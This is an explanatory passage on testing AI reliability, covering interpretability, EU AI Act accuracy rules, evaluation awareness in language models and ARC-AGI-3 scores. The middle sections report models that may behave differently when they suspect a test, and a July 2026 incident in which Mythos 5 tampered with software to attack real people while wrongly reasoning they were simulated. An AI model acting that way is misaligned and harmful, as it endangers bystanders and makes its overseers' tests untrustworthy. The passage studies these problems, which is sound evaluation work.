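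Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that predictive success is never enough to establish reliability. If a strange new theory correctly predicted the lottery numbers, we still wouldn't accept it. We trust scientific predictions partly because they follow from a few assumptions that have held across many subjects. A network's predictions may depend on its architecture, starting weights and small details of its training, and nobody knows which of these matter. Scorzato calls a model interpretable if people can grasp the assumptions that determine its output, even if they can't follow every calculation, and argues that they can't properly assess a model's reliability unless it is interpretable in this sense. This requirement does not apply where someone can check each output independently, as when a network suggests drugs that a laboratory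 then tests.

Requiring engineers to understand a network is too strong as a general condition. The 3/n bound on the error rate requires independent sampling and correct labels, but no knowledge of the network. If two networks each complete 300,000 suitable trials without an error, the same bound applies to both, even if engineers understand only one of them.

Understanding how a model classifies inputs becomes important when conditions may change. Scorzato points out that assuming the data will stay the same doesn't help unless we can say what about them must stay the same. Engineers who know that A relies on the background know to check whether the backgrounds have changed. They can also predict that A will fail on the coast before they have any coastal pictures, which they couldn't do from its test results in the marsh alone.

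How useful a reliability test is depends on how well its data can represent future use. A camera in a factory may photograph the same parts under the same lamps for years, so a large random sample from the production line could be enough. A car driven in many countries will meet conditions that no sample contains. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues discuss, argues that a process only has to be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual ones, but for the car it is hard to say in advance which circumstances those are.

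Explanations of a network's behavior can also be wrong. Grote and colleagues cite evidence that popular explanation methods disagree with one another and that attackers can manipulate them, so an engineer may end up using one unreliable model to judge another. It makes more sense to use an explanation to suggest a new test, such as the one in which DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers on X-rays.

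### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep performance consistent throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how developers measured it. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings, and developers may use backups to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also protect the systems against adversarial examples and attacks that tamper with the training data.

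The article sets no failure rate, unlike the levels for cars and aircraft. It also allows a developer to measure accuracy on data that differ from the data the system will receive in use. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. To describe these well, a developer would need stress tests as well as an overall score.

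An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. An ordinary image classifier cannot recognise that it is being tested, but a language model may. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for behaviour its developers did not intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test.

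A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model, and counted only the transcripts in which these signs were linked to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the share of such transcripts was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three other recent Anthropic models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

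If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehavior could be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of test cases, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of cases, it misbehaves in about 0.18% of the rest. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, it misbehaves in 2.5% of the rest, which is 25 times the measured rate. This example illustrates a bad case, and suspicion may often make no difference. Testers could check by running the same task with more and fewer signs of a test and comparing the results.

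A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack uninvolved real people by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

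Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is safer because a model that, during a test, wrongly classifies its surroundings as simulated could make the same mistake after deployment.

### Tests of novelty that age quickly

It is also difficult to find inputs that are unfamiliar to a language model. Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can test a model on unseen data if its training data included most of the internet. One answer is to invent new tasks, such as the simple puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026.

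By September, a model had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two setups. The standard setup lets a model save notes and carry them forward. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the later adapter score for GPT-6.2 Astra. The November scores on the standard setup come from two articles by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

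| Model | Date | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | no score given |

Training can't explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, because the model is the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

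The low scores from March are therefore a poor guide to what models could do by the end of the year, and some of the earlier failures happened because the setup made models forget things. The near-perfect scores show that GPT-6 Astra can learn the rules of new puzzle games, but they don't measure its error rate on medical records or legal contracts. A company that plans to use the model for such work would have to test it on that work, with the same memory settings its staff will use.
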